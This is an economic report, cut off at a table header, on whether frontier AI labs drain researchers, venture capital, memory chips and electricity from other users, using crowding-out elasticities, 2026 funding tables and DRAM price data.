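# The movement of researchers, capital, chips and electricity to frontier AI labs

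## What is moving to frontier AI labs, and how to tell a drain from growth

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These labs need researchers, investors' money, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Their use of all four has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Universities also need AI researchers, young companies need investors, phone makers need memory chips, and households need electricity.

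Whether the labs grow at other users' expense is disputed. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, argue that universities are already losing researchers to them. The technology-policy think tank ITIF, in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), denies that data centres inevitably raise household electricity bills. Both could be right, since the markets for researchers and electricity are very different.

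A drain is a movement of people or resources to frontier labs that leaves other users with less than they would otherwise have had. If supply grows as fast as the labs do, even a large movement is not a drain. Most real cases are a mixture of drain and growth.

### Labs, hyperscalers and the "AI sector"

Most published figures describe groups much larger than the frontier labs. Usually the group is the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that build data centres for themselves and for the labs. *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks five of them: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Hyperscalers and labs overlap. For example, Google owns a frontier lab and also rents chips to a rival lab, Anthropic. The "AI sector" is broader and can include chip designers, robotics firms and companies that build products on other companies'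 models.

*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on AI safety, defines "frontier developers" by computing power. According to the National Law Review, the term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A fixed computing threshold suits a statute, but it does not identify the most capable models for long, because more companies cross it as chips improve.

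The gap between the labs and the rest is easiest to see in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts the AI chips at work in data centres and weights each by its processing power. On that measure, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used perhaps 20% to 30%. The total is probably still under half when the labs inside Google and Meta are included. Google and Meta own about a third of all AI compute, but they use much of it to serve cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements that people see.

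These estimates are rough, and Epoch AI calls them more tentative than its usual data. The labs' share has probably risen since. Even so, attributing all AI compute to the frontier labs overstates their share at least twofold. The error can be far larger for electricity. Our World in Data estimates that data centres use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that AI accounts for about a third of that. If electricity use roughly follows compute, the five labs used less than 0.25% of the world's electricity.

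### Counting a dollar once

Labs use money to obtain the other resources. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with $6.8 billion going to compute and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Pay in the same quarter came to $1.7 billion, or about $107,000 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

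In Epoch AI's model, a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of buildings and machines spread over their working lives. Servers make up 60% of that. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total, under the model's assumptions about prices and usage. Doubling the power price would add only 7% to the operator's costs and give it little reason to use less, which matters to anyone sharing a grid with the data centre. In the AI chips inside the servers, memory now accounts for 63% of component costs.

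One dollar can show up as venture capital, as a lab's compute spending, as a hyperscaler's investment and as a memory maker's sales, so adding those figures would count it four times. The risk of double counting is greatest where a lab's investor is also its supplier. Amazon has put $18 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Such ties are common. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.2% of the investment entering AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Of the money AI firms invested in other AI firms, 46.4% went into deals between firms that also had a supply relationship.

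Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion that lenders committed for Google-designed chips. The borrower is a separate company set up to buy the equipment and lease it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, and the chip supplier Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. The loan, purchase, lease and guarantee all concern the same machines, and none of them appears in a tally of Anthropic's share sales.

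A lab can also raise much more money than it has spent on people, chips or electricity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as showing $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand. Other start-ups may already have lost investment because of that unspent cash, but nobody has yet lost chips or engineers to it. It is safest to measure each resource in its own units (people, chips, megawatt-hours) and to count money only when asking who else sought the investment.

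### A smaller share of something larger

Much of the alarm about the labs rests on shares, and a share can fall while the thing itself grows. Epoch AI offers an illustration that makes the point better than it was meant to. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After one year the two labs' share has risen to about 27% and everyone else's has dropped from 80% to 73%. Yet everyone else has 2.75 times as much compute as before. Run the same sum for five years and the others' share is down to 16%, while their compute has multiplied nearly fifty-fold. (Epoch AI does not expect growth at that pace to last.)

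Something similar happened with the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 systems built since 2019 and finds that companies' share of total performance grew rapidly, while the total doubled every nine months. With the total growing that fast, universities and governments could lose 60% of their share in a year and still have as much computing power as before.

A country's share of AI researchers can fall even when it has gained more researchers than it has lost. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, tracks authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The share working in the United States fell from 46% in 2022 to 34% in 2025. But the country had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in the 2025 sample, measured by comparing where people took their first degree with where they now work.

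Levels can also mislead, but in the opposite direction. A computer science department that grows from 50 staff to 60 has suffered a drain if it would have reached 75 without the labs' hiring. Neither its share of the field nor its headcount shows this. Identifying a drain requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the labs had wanted less, which nobody can observe directly.

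### The crowding-out share

Economists can tell a drain from growth by using the crowding-out share, which is the percentage of the labs' extra use of a resource that comes from other users cutting back rather than from new supply. It ranges from zero, when new supply covers all of the extra use, to 100%, when other users give up all of it.

The size of the share depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. Call the elasticity of supply e_s. Call the size of other users' elasticity of demand e_d, leaving off the minus sign, since people buy less when the price goes up. Now let the labs buy an extra amount equal to x per cent of the market. The price has to rise until those units come from somewhere. If it rises by p per cent, suppliers provide e_s × p per cent more and other users buy e_d × p per cent less, and the two together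 must make up what the labs took:

x = (e_s + e_d) × p

The other users' part of this is e_d × p. Divide it by the whole, and the price rise cancels out:

crowding-out share = e_d / (e_s + e_d)

In a hypothetical market of 100 units, the labs want 6 more and e_d is 0.5, so a 10% price rise makes other users cut back by 5%.

| Elasticity of supply (e_s) | Price rise | New supply | Other users' cut | Crowding-out share |
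| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 unit | 5 units | 83% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 4 units | 2 units | 33% |

The labs want the same 6 units in both rows, and other users behave in the same way. Only the suppliers differ.

The formula assumes that the labs start as small buyers, but this matters little. If they already hold 20% of the market, the first result falls from 83% to 80%, and if they hold half, it falls to 71%, because there are fewer other users to draw from. The assumption of a single market price is a bigger problem. A lab can offer one star researcher a fortune without raising every lecturer's pay. New data centres, hospitals and housing projects wait in a queue to connect to the grid, so a hospital can be delayed whatever the price of power. The elasticities are also hard to measure, and the 0.5 used here is only an illustration. The formula is a guide to what to look for,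 chiefly how quickly supply can respond.

The supply of the resources that labs want responds slowly to demand. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the American government spent more on research, a significant fraction of the money went into higher wages because the number of research workers barely increased. He studied public spending, but labs that bid for experts face the same limit, because a doctorate takes years and experience takes longer. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that subsidizing companies' demand for scientists achieves little unless universities train more of them.

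Some parts of the physical supply can expand faster than others. The cloud company CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that it needed about three months to install newly delivered hardware, and it later cut that to weeks. Chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. Epoch AI points out that a site with permits and a large power connection is not interchangeable with an empty field.

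This scarcity need not be permanent. High prices encourage students to train and companies to build, so e_s rises over time and a market can move from the first row of the table towards the second. That shift is not automatic, because other users also find substitutes or give up, which raises e_d. If both elasticities reach 1.0, the crowding-out share is 50%.

### Three questions for every case

Telling a drain from growth requires knowing whether others ended up with less than they would have had, whether the labs caused that loss, and whether it reverses.

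A rising price is often the first sign of a loss. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. If the price elasticity of demand (e_d) is 0.5, that rise would leave other users with about 15% less compute than they would otherwise have bought, even if they ended the year with more than they started. Where there is no common price, losses have to be judged against something else, for example an earlier trend or a similar group that the labs do not recruit from.

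It is usually harder to show that the labs caused a loss than to show that the loss happened. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of higher chip prices, but holds that the labs are not wholly responsible for the building boom they started. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention massive losses of federal funding at American universities. Those losses would push researchers out even if no lab were hiring. ITIF similarly argues that people who treat higher electricity bills as the inevitable result of data centres have mistaken the source of the problem.

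Some losses are temporary. A professor on a leave of absence keeps the university post while working elsewhere for a fixed time, so the department may get its teacher back. Other arrangements commit resources for a long time. At Lake Mariner, one of the sites where Anthropic will run its chips, the initial lease lasts ten years, with options for ten more.

Headcounts are a poor measure of the loss when the people who leave are overseers: university critics, outside testers, or officials with the technical knowledge to examine an AI system and question its maker's claims. The formula treats all units as interchangeable, but a government team may have only one or two people who can run a particular kind of test. When they leave, the testing stops, even though the team has lost only a small part of its staff. The lab that hires them gains the knowledge the government has lost, which widens the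 gap between the two.

Schneier and Sanders say the flow of researchers into industry threatens independent critique and ethical scrutiny, among other things. A safety researcher who moves to a lab may do better work there, with more compute and access to unreleased models. No expertise is lost, but there is one fewer expert to scrutinize the labs from outside. The lab's higher offer doesn't show that the move was worthwhile for everyone, because the public benefits from good oversight but can bid for it only through government and university salaries.

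## Venture capital in 2026 and what was left for other start-ups

Labs can outbid a university or a government office for staff because investors keep funding them. Much of that money has come from private share sales, which databases record as venture capital. In 2026 a handful of those sales were large enough to change the totals for the whole market.

### How venture capital works

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies. Pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families supply most of the money. These investors, called limited partners, commit a sum for about ten years and let the firm that runs the fund choose the companies. That firm usually keeps about a fifth of the profits.

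Most start-ups return little or nothing, so a fund depends on a few very large successes. If a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies and one stake grows fortyfold, the fund gets $200 million back even if the other nineteen fail. Investors therefore turn down many sound businesses that could never grow that much.

In a funding round, a company sells new shares at an agreed price. Early rounds are called seed rounds, and later ones are named by letter, starting with Series A. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors who valued the company at $900 billion before the investment, so they received 65/965 of it, or about 6.7%. The announced size of a round can include money committed earlier. Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026) note in *Venture Monitor*, the quarterly report of the data firm PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), that investors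 had already committed $15 billion of that $65 billion.

Investors mostly get their cash back through an exit, when a start-up lists on a stock market or another company buys it. The fund passes the proceeds to its limited partners, who often commit them to new funds. If there are few exits for a few years, new funds find it hard to raise money, whatever the labs are doing.

### The record quarters

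Crunchbase, which keeps a database of start-ups, counted $305 billion of venture funding worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*). AI companies took about $242 billion of it (insights4vc, *AI Captured 80% of Global Venture Funding*). Most of that, almost $189 billion, went to four companies. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) lists $122 billion for OpenAI, $30.6 billion for Anthropic, $20 billion for xAI and $16 billion for the self-driving taxi company Waymo.

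The other trackers also show a very large first quarter followed by two smaller ones, though their totals differ somewhat. KPMG's figures for the first two quarters come from its *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), and its third-quarter figure comes from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Totals from the research firm CB Insights appear in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

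| Tracker (billions of dollars) | Area | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crunchbase | World | 305 | 205 | 159 | 679 |
| KPMG | World | 333 | 227 | 171 | 731 |
| CB Insights | World | 291 | 220 | 187 | 698 |
| PitchBook-NVCA | United States | 267 | 145 | 103 | 516 |

(Some of these quarters come from subtraction or from growth rates. Crunchbase's nine-month total exceeds the sum of its quarters, probably because it keeps adding deals that it hears of late.)

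OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase, or 43% of the $510 billion in venture funding raised worldwide. Their share of American funding was higher. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* puts it at over 60%, citing PitchBook, but dividing the total of the two companies' three funding rounds by PitchBook's half-year figure of $412.7 billion gives 53%.

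AI companies as a whole took 82.7% of American venture money through September, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. Worldwide, there were 23% fewer deals in the third quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, and CB Insights counted about 23,500 over nine months, 18.1% fewer than a year earlier. In the United States, however, Stanford and colleagues estimate 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, compared with 16,348 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would be the busiest year since 2021. More than half of the 9,646 deals were companies' first venture rounds. So American venture money became far more concentrated without any drop in the number of companies receiving it.

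### What counts as AI

Estimates of AI's share of venture funding vary widely by source. For 2025, the consultancy Bain classed a little over a quarter of global venture funding as AI, while PitchBook's data, in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), put the share above half. Global venture funding was about $440 billion that year, so roughly $100 billion counts as either AI or non-AI funding depending on the definition used.

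PitchBook defines AI companies broadly, including the payments company Stripe, the company-card provider Ramp and the drone maker Anduril. Nearly every software company now has some AI in its product, and founders have good reason to mention it to investors. A broader label leaves less to count as "other start-ups", so some of the apparent decline of non-AI companies must be relabelling.

Trackers also disagree about what counts as venture capital. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports Crunchbase's figure of $102 billion for AI in the third quarter of 2026, or 64% of the total. CB Insights reports almost the same amount for AI, $103.3 billion, but that is only 55% of its larger total. CB Insights lists a $2.2 billion deal for Liverpool Football Club among the biggest in Europe.

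### The dollars left over

AI's share of investment can't show whether other start-ups lost funding, for the reasons given earlier, so the table below uses dollars. *Venture Monitor* has US totals for all companies and for AI companies since 2016, and the last column is the difference between them. The 2026 row combines the 82.7% share with a nine-month total of $515.8 billion, which *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* (Didymus, 2026) also reports.

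| US venture funding (billions of dollars) | All companies | AI companies | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 118.0 |
| 2020 | 176.1 | 49.8 | 126.3 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 |
| 2026, January to September | 515.8 | 426.6 | 89.2 |

At the 2026 pace, companies outside AI will raise about $119 billion this year, more than in any of the previous three years and almost exactly what they raised in 2019. Consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2019, so the money buys less. These companies have not shared in the boom, but their funding has not shrunk during the labs' record year.

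The share of American venture money going to rounds under $100 million also fell, from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. These rounds raised about $94 billion in 2024 and $106 billion in 2025. They raised $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on pace for about $103 billion for the year.

The labs may still have drained money from other start-ups, whose funding might have grown without them. Suppose that without the AI boom, both AI companies and everyone else would now be raising what they raised in 2021, the best year on record for companies outside AI. AI companies are then raising about $448 billion a year more than they would have, and everyone else about $119 billion less. If AI caused the entire shortfall, 26% of the extra money going to AI companies would otherwise have gone to others. This is an upper estimate, because it blames AI for the whole shortfall and money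 was unusually cheap in 2021. Compared with 2019, companies outside AI have no shortfall before adjusting for inflation.

Even a low crowding-out share could hurt, though, because the labs' rounds are so big. If 10% of AI's extra $448 billion came out of other start-ups' funding, those companies would lose $45 billion a year, more than a quarter of what they would otherwise have raised.

In the third quarter, Anthropic raised nothing comparable to its May round, and American AI funding fell to about $71 billion, from an average of $178 billion in the previous two quarters. If AI companies had been absorbing money that other start-ups wanted, some of that $107 billion should have gone to those start-ups. They raised about $32 billion, $4 billion more than before. This suggests that most of the money in the giant rounds was never available to a typical start-up, although one quarter is weak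 evidence because investors take months to change their plans.

### Biotech, climate technology and ordinary software

A steady total can hide trouble in one sector, but the evidence on share sales in biotech is thin. *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025) cites Crunchbase's worldwide figure of $15.8 billion for healthcare and biotech in the third quarter of 2025. The sector was the third largest that quarter, close behind hardware, but a single quarter cannot show a trend.

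American health start-ups took out 210 loans worth $3.9 billion in 2019 and 206 loans worth $7.5 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they took out only 43, worth $3.1 billion. Some loans are reported late, but the number has fallen too steeply for that to explain all of it. A few established borrowers still get large sums while smaller ones go without. Stanford and colleagues describe the same split among borrowers of every kind, and say traditional lenders pulled back after 2022, a period that included the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

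Climate technology may be gaining from the labs' growth. In August 2026 the home-battery company Base Power raised $1 billion in one of several unusually large clean-energy rounds listed in AlleyWatch's *The August 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026). Energy companies of all kinds raised at least $10 billion worldwide in the third quarter. Data centres need power around the clock, which improves the prospects of nuclear, geothermal and long-duration storage companies. Start-ups working on low-carbon cement or cattle methane don't benefit from this demand, and the energy total doesn't show how they fared.

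Software outside AI looks weakest. KPMG counted a record $225.2 billion of software funding worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. If that total includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the remaining software companies raised about $53 billion, compared with a quarterly average of $60 billion in 2021. Many of those companies also sell AI, so ordinary software companies must have raised less. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for a second consecutive quarter while the wider American market was strong.

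The labs may well have caused part of the decline in software start-up funding without diverting capital from it. An investor who expects Claude or ChatGPT to replace a bookkeeping program will not fund it, even with cash to spare. AI coding tools also make software cheaper to write, so a new company can start with less money.

Funding outside America varied widely. European start-ups had their best funding quarter in four years in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026), although CB Insights recorded 21% fewer European deals than in the previous quarter. *Third quarter venture capital funding falls to lowest level in 10 years* (Kitson, 2026) reports that funding for Irish technology companies fell 45% to €113.8 million, their lowest third-quarter total in ten years. Two or three deals can cause a swing that large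 in a market as small as Ireland's.

### Interest rates, missing exits and subsidies

Funding outside AI fell most sharply before the labs' giant rounds, dropping by 60%, from $237.4 billion in 2021 to $95.6 billion in 2023. AI funding also fell over those two years, by 42%. If AI companies had been pulling money away from the others, their own funding would have risen.

Interest rates explain much of that fall. A start-up's profits are years away, so they are worth less today when government bonds pay well. Rates were close to zero in 2021, rose sharply in 2022 and have stayed high. The yield on ten-year American government bonds ended the third quarter of 2026 at 5.27%, according to *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. High rates hurt AI companies too. CoreWeave, which borrowed heavily to build AI data centres, has bonds yielding 15%.

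The shortage of exits has lasted longer and probably matters more now. At the end of 2025, 41% of American unicorns (private companies worth $1 billion or more) had not raised money since at least 2022 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). Many of them sold shares in 2021 at prices nobody will pay today. Stakes in companies that last raised money that year now sell at a 59.1% discount, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). These companies can't go public without admitting the loss, so their investors wait, and the limited partners get nothing to reinvest.

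American venture funds raised $222.4 billion in 2022 but only $74.9 billion in 2025, and the number of funds halved from 1,817 to 907. Fundraising has recovered in 2026, to $72.4 billion in six months, but mainly for the biggest firms. Five firms took 73.1% of new commitments in the first quarter, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Rick Zullo, who runs a small fund that invests in energy, insurance and other older industries, says he has never seen a market so divided between haves and have-nots.

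The labs could plausibly be crowding out small venture funds and the start-ups they back. Pension funds and endowments limit how much they put into venture capital, and many want a share of OpenAI or Anthropic. When they commit money to a large venture firm that can offer one, they often have less for small funds, which are the most likely to back an unfashionable company at the start. However, the number of new funds had been falling since 2022, when the labs' funding rounds were still small.

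Subsidies matter most for climate and biotech companies. Congress cut tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars in 2025, which would have discouraged investors in those fields with or without an AI boom. It also let the government's research grants for small companies lapse, but has since restored them through 2031. Many biotech companies start with one of these grants, which pay for early work and don't require them to give up shares.

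### Whose money it was

Venture funds could not have paid for the giant rounds with the money they had raised. From the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026, American venture funds raised $147 billion in new commitments, while American start-ups raised $732 billion. Money left over from earlier years covered some of the gap. The rest came from investors outside the venture industry, including technology companies, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest for governments.

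It is hard to say how much each group paid. Stanford and colleagues count $330.1 billion of American deals with corporate investors in the first half of 2026, but that is the full value of every round in which a corporation took part. If a chip maker puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion counts. KPMG (2026) uses the same method in reporting $149.1 billion of corporate-backed investment worldwide in the second quarter. It is more useful to know that only about $33 billion of American funding in the first half came in rounds without any corporation, hedge fund or other investor from outside the venture industry.

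Ordinary venture funds also have little reason to buy into a lab this late. Anthropic would have to be worth more than $38 trillion for an investor in its May round to make forty times their stake. In the same issue of *Venture Monitor*, Ginger Chambless of JPMorgan Chase compares such investments to private infrastructure finance, with very large cheques and long waits. A sovereign fund that turned down OpenAI might have bought a port or government bonds, and probably would not have put much of the money into a seed-stage biotech company.

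Outside investors have nevertheless become scarcer for other start-ups. Corporations took part in 21.1% of American venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade. Stanford and colleagues say many are holding on to cash to cover their own rising AI costs. Crossover investors, who buy shares in both private and listed companies, joined fewer deals than at any time since 2019, although the deals they joined were worth $325.1 billion, more than double the total for all of 2025. Start-ups that are too big for a seed fund and too small to list used to rely on them. The drop in their deals is the best evidence that the AI boom has cost other start-ups money, but the shortage of exits would have made these investors cautious anyway.

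### When a supplier invests in its own customer

Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in labs because much of the money comes back to them as sales. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which has committed to spend far more than that on Amazon's cloud. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, invested more than $40 billion in AI companies' shares in the first four months of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. That is over half of what all American venture funds raised in six months.

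In a simple example of such a deal, a chip maker pays a lab $10 billion for new shares, and the lab spends the money on the maker's chips, which cost $3 billion to produce. The chip maker gets its cash back, records $10 billion of sales, and holds shares that effectively cost it $3 billion. In effect the lab has paid for its chips in shares, but venture databases still count the deal as a $10 billion funding round.

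The chip maker invested that $10 billion in order to sell chips, so the money was never available to other start-ups. The deal took nothing from other chip users if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. But if chips are scarce, another customer would have paid $10 billion for them and now has to wait. In that case the deal leaves less compute for others, even though it appears in the venture figures.

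These deals let a lab grow faster than its own revenue would allow and give the supplier a customer that is unlikely to leave. But if the lab runs into trouble, the supplier loses a large customer just as its shares in the lab lose value. The supplier's sales figures are also a weaker sign of demand than they seem, since part of the money was its own. Because such deals are common among AI firms, a failure at one lab could spread to others.

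### The move to the stock market

The largest private labs are now moving from venture capital to the stock market. SpaceX bought xAI in a $250 billion merger in the first quarter and listed in June, raising $75 billion in the largest stock-market listing ever. By the middle of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to list. Anthropic has since published its prospectus, while OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to 虎嗅网.

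A listed lab can raise money from mutual funds, index funds and households, a far larger pool than venture capital, so any crowding out is spread across thousands of companies. Recent rule changes let new listings enter stock indexes sooner, and index funds that have to buy a lab's shares must hold a little less of everything else. Companies planning to list at about the same time probably have the most to lose. Stanford and colleagues say the second half of 2026 will show how much institutional money is left for them. A fairly reassuring mid-year estimate from JPMorgan put American listings in 2026, excluding the very largest, at $60 billion to $70 billion, up from $43 billion in 2025.

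The listings could also bring money back to small companies. Early investors in the labs will be able to sell their shares, and limited partners can commit the proceeds to new funds. Conor Moore, who heads KPMG's private-company practice, hopes that this will revive early-stage investment. But the gains will go to investors who own shares in the labs, and many funds and their limited partners own none. The gains also depend on the share price. Axios reported that SpaceX's shares at one point fell to 15% below their listing price. A similar fall at Anthropic or OpenAI would leave limited partners with less to reinvest.

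Once the labs are listed on the stock market, their share sales will no longer count as venture funding. AI's proportion of venture funding may then fall sharply even while the labs raise more money than ever.

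## The memory chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

Much of what labs pay for compute goes toward memory, which phones, laptops and cars also need. The contract price of a standard memory chip rose almost fivefold between August 2025 and November 2026. The evidence that AI took supply from other users is much stronger for memory than for venture capital.

### Ordinary and stacked memory

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of a device. It holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. PCs and servers mostly use DDR5 or the older DDR4, phones use a low-power version, and cars use DRAM in their screens and driver-assistance systems. Devices store photos and files in NAND flash, a different kind of chip that the companies that make DRAM also make.

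High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin DRAM chips that sits right beside an AI processor and has thousands of tiny vertical connections running through it. One stack of HBM3E, the version in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, moves 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes of data a second, compared with 50 to 100 gigabytes for a DDR5 module, according to *Total Recall*, Naji's report for the investment bank William Blair. AI chips need this speed because they read large parts of a model from memory for every word they generate.

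AI data centres also buy a lot of ordinary DRAM. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, rely heavily on general-purpose servers with large amounts of DDR5, according to *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) from DRAMeXchange, the memory-price service of the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce. AI demand can therefore leave less memory for phone makers even where no HBM is involved.

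### How one kind displaces the other

Makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same kind of silicon wafer, in the same factories. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on the market shares in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). When their factories are full, each wafer used for HBM leaves one fewer for ordinary DRAM.

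A wafer of HBM also holds much less memory than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Each chip needs extra area for the vertical connections, and one bad chip can ruin a whole stack. According to S&P Global (2026), Micron says that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is rising. An investor's notes on an earlier Micron call, *Q2-25 FY24 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, give the ratio as 3 to 1 for HBM3E and more than 4 to 1 for the later HBM4E.

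Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer yields 2,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM and that makers switch 10,000 wafers a month to HBM.

| Millions of gigabytes a month | Ratio of 3 to 1 | Ratio of 4 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary memory lost | 20 | 20 |
| HBM gained | 6.7 | 5 |
| Fall in total memory | 13.3 | 15 |

The 20 million gigabytes would have supplied 2.5 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. Nvidia announced 288 gigabytes of HBM for each of its Rubin AI processors. At 3 to 1, making that much HBM means giving up 864 gigabytes of other memory, enough for 108 such phones.

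Memory makers accept this trade when HBM pays better. At 3 to 1, a gigabyte of HBM has to sell for three times as much as a gigabyte of DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer. For several years HBM sold for enough, and Naji says its higher revenue and profit per wafer pushed makers towards it. Ordinary DRAM then became so expensive that the advantage disappeared. By October 2025, TrendForce expected DDR5 to be more profitable than HBM3E in 2026 (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). Phone and PC makers gained little from this, because memory makers were sending the DDR5 to data centres.

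Long contracts hold the new pattern in place. By the end of 2025, Micron had promised its entire 2026 output of HBM to customers. American cloud companies have also signed multi-year agreements for ordinary server memory, and Evertiq reports that price ceilings in such agreements cover nearly half of the volume that buyers purchase. *D램 장기계약 뜯어보니…삼성은 '선수금', SK하이닉스는 '시장가 반영'* (이, 2026) reports that Samsung takes money in advance, while SK hynix lets the contract price follow the market. A phone maker cannot buy the chips committed under these contracts, even if it would pay more. The ceilings also mean that memory makers can raise prices further only for customers without one.

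### Prices from mid-2025 to November 2026

DRAM has two prices. Makers sell most of it at contract prices, which they negotiate with large buyers every month or quarter. Distributors trade small lots from day to day at spot prices. Spot prices react faster than contract prices and can move in the opposite direction for months.

Contract prices rose more than forecasters expected. In September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) forecast that prices would fall in the first half of 2026, though by less than before. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported that TrendForce first forecast a rise of 8% to 13% in ordinary DRAM prices for the last quarter of 2025, then raised the forecast to 18% to 23%, and by late November to 45% to 50%. In February 2026, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record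 Highs* (2026) raised the forecast increase for the first quarter from 55% to 60% up to 90% to 95%. If the last forecast for each quarter was right, contract prices nearly tripled in six months.

Price increases have been smaller since the summer. TrendForce forecast increases of 13% to 18% for the third quarter and 10% to 15% for the fourth. One reason is that suppliers had already built expected increases into their second-quarter prices, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

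The monthly contract price of a standard PC memory chip reached $25 in August 2026, 4.4 times the price a year earlier (이데일리, *D램 가격 또 최고치…8월 25달러로 작년 동기 대비 4.4배*, 2026). That puts the August 2025 price at about $5.70. In November 2026 the price was a record $28, but only 1.8% higher than in October (东方财富网, *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温*, 2026). Newer chips started from a higher price and rose less steeply. A DDR5 chip cost about $52 in October, a little more than twice its price at the end of 2025 (东方财富网, *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价*, 2026).

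Spot prices have already started to fall. Buyers were resisting higher quotes in June 2026 (Read, *Memory Spot Price Update*), though DDR5 modules still reached record spot prices in July (Han, 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*). By mid-November sellers were cutting prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further falls, and DDR4 prices were the weakest (서, 2026, *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*). Contract prices for DRAM may follow, as they did for NAND flash, where spot prices fell by about 20% before the contract price dropped 8% in November, its first fall in 23 months.

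### Who went without

In December 2025 the market research firm IDC published *Global Memory Shortage Crisis*, which gives two scenarios for how badly the shortage might hurt phone and PC sales in 2026.

| IDC's scenarios for 2026 | Shipments, moderate | Shipments, pessimistic | Average price, moderate | Average price, pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
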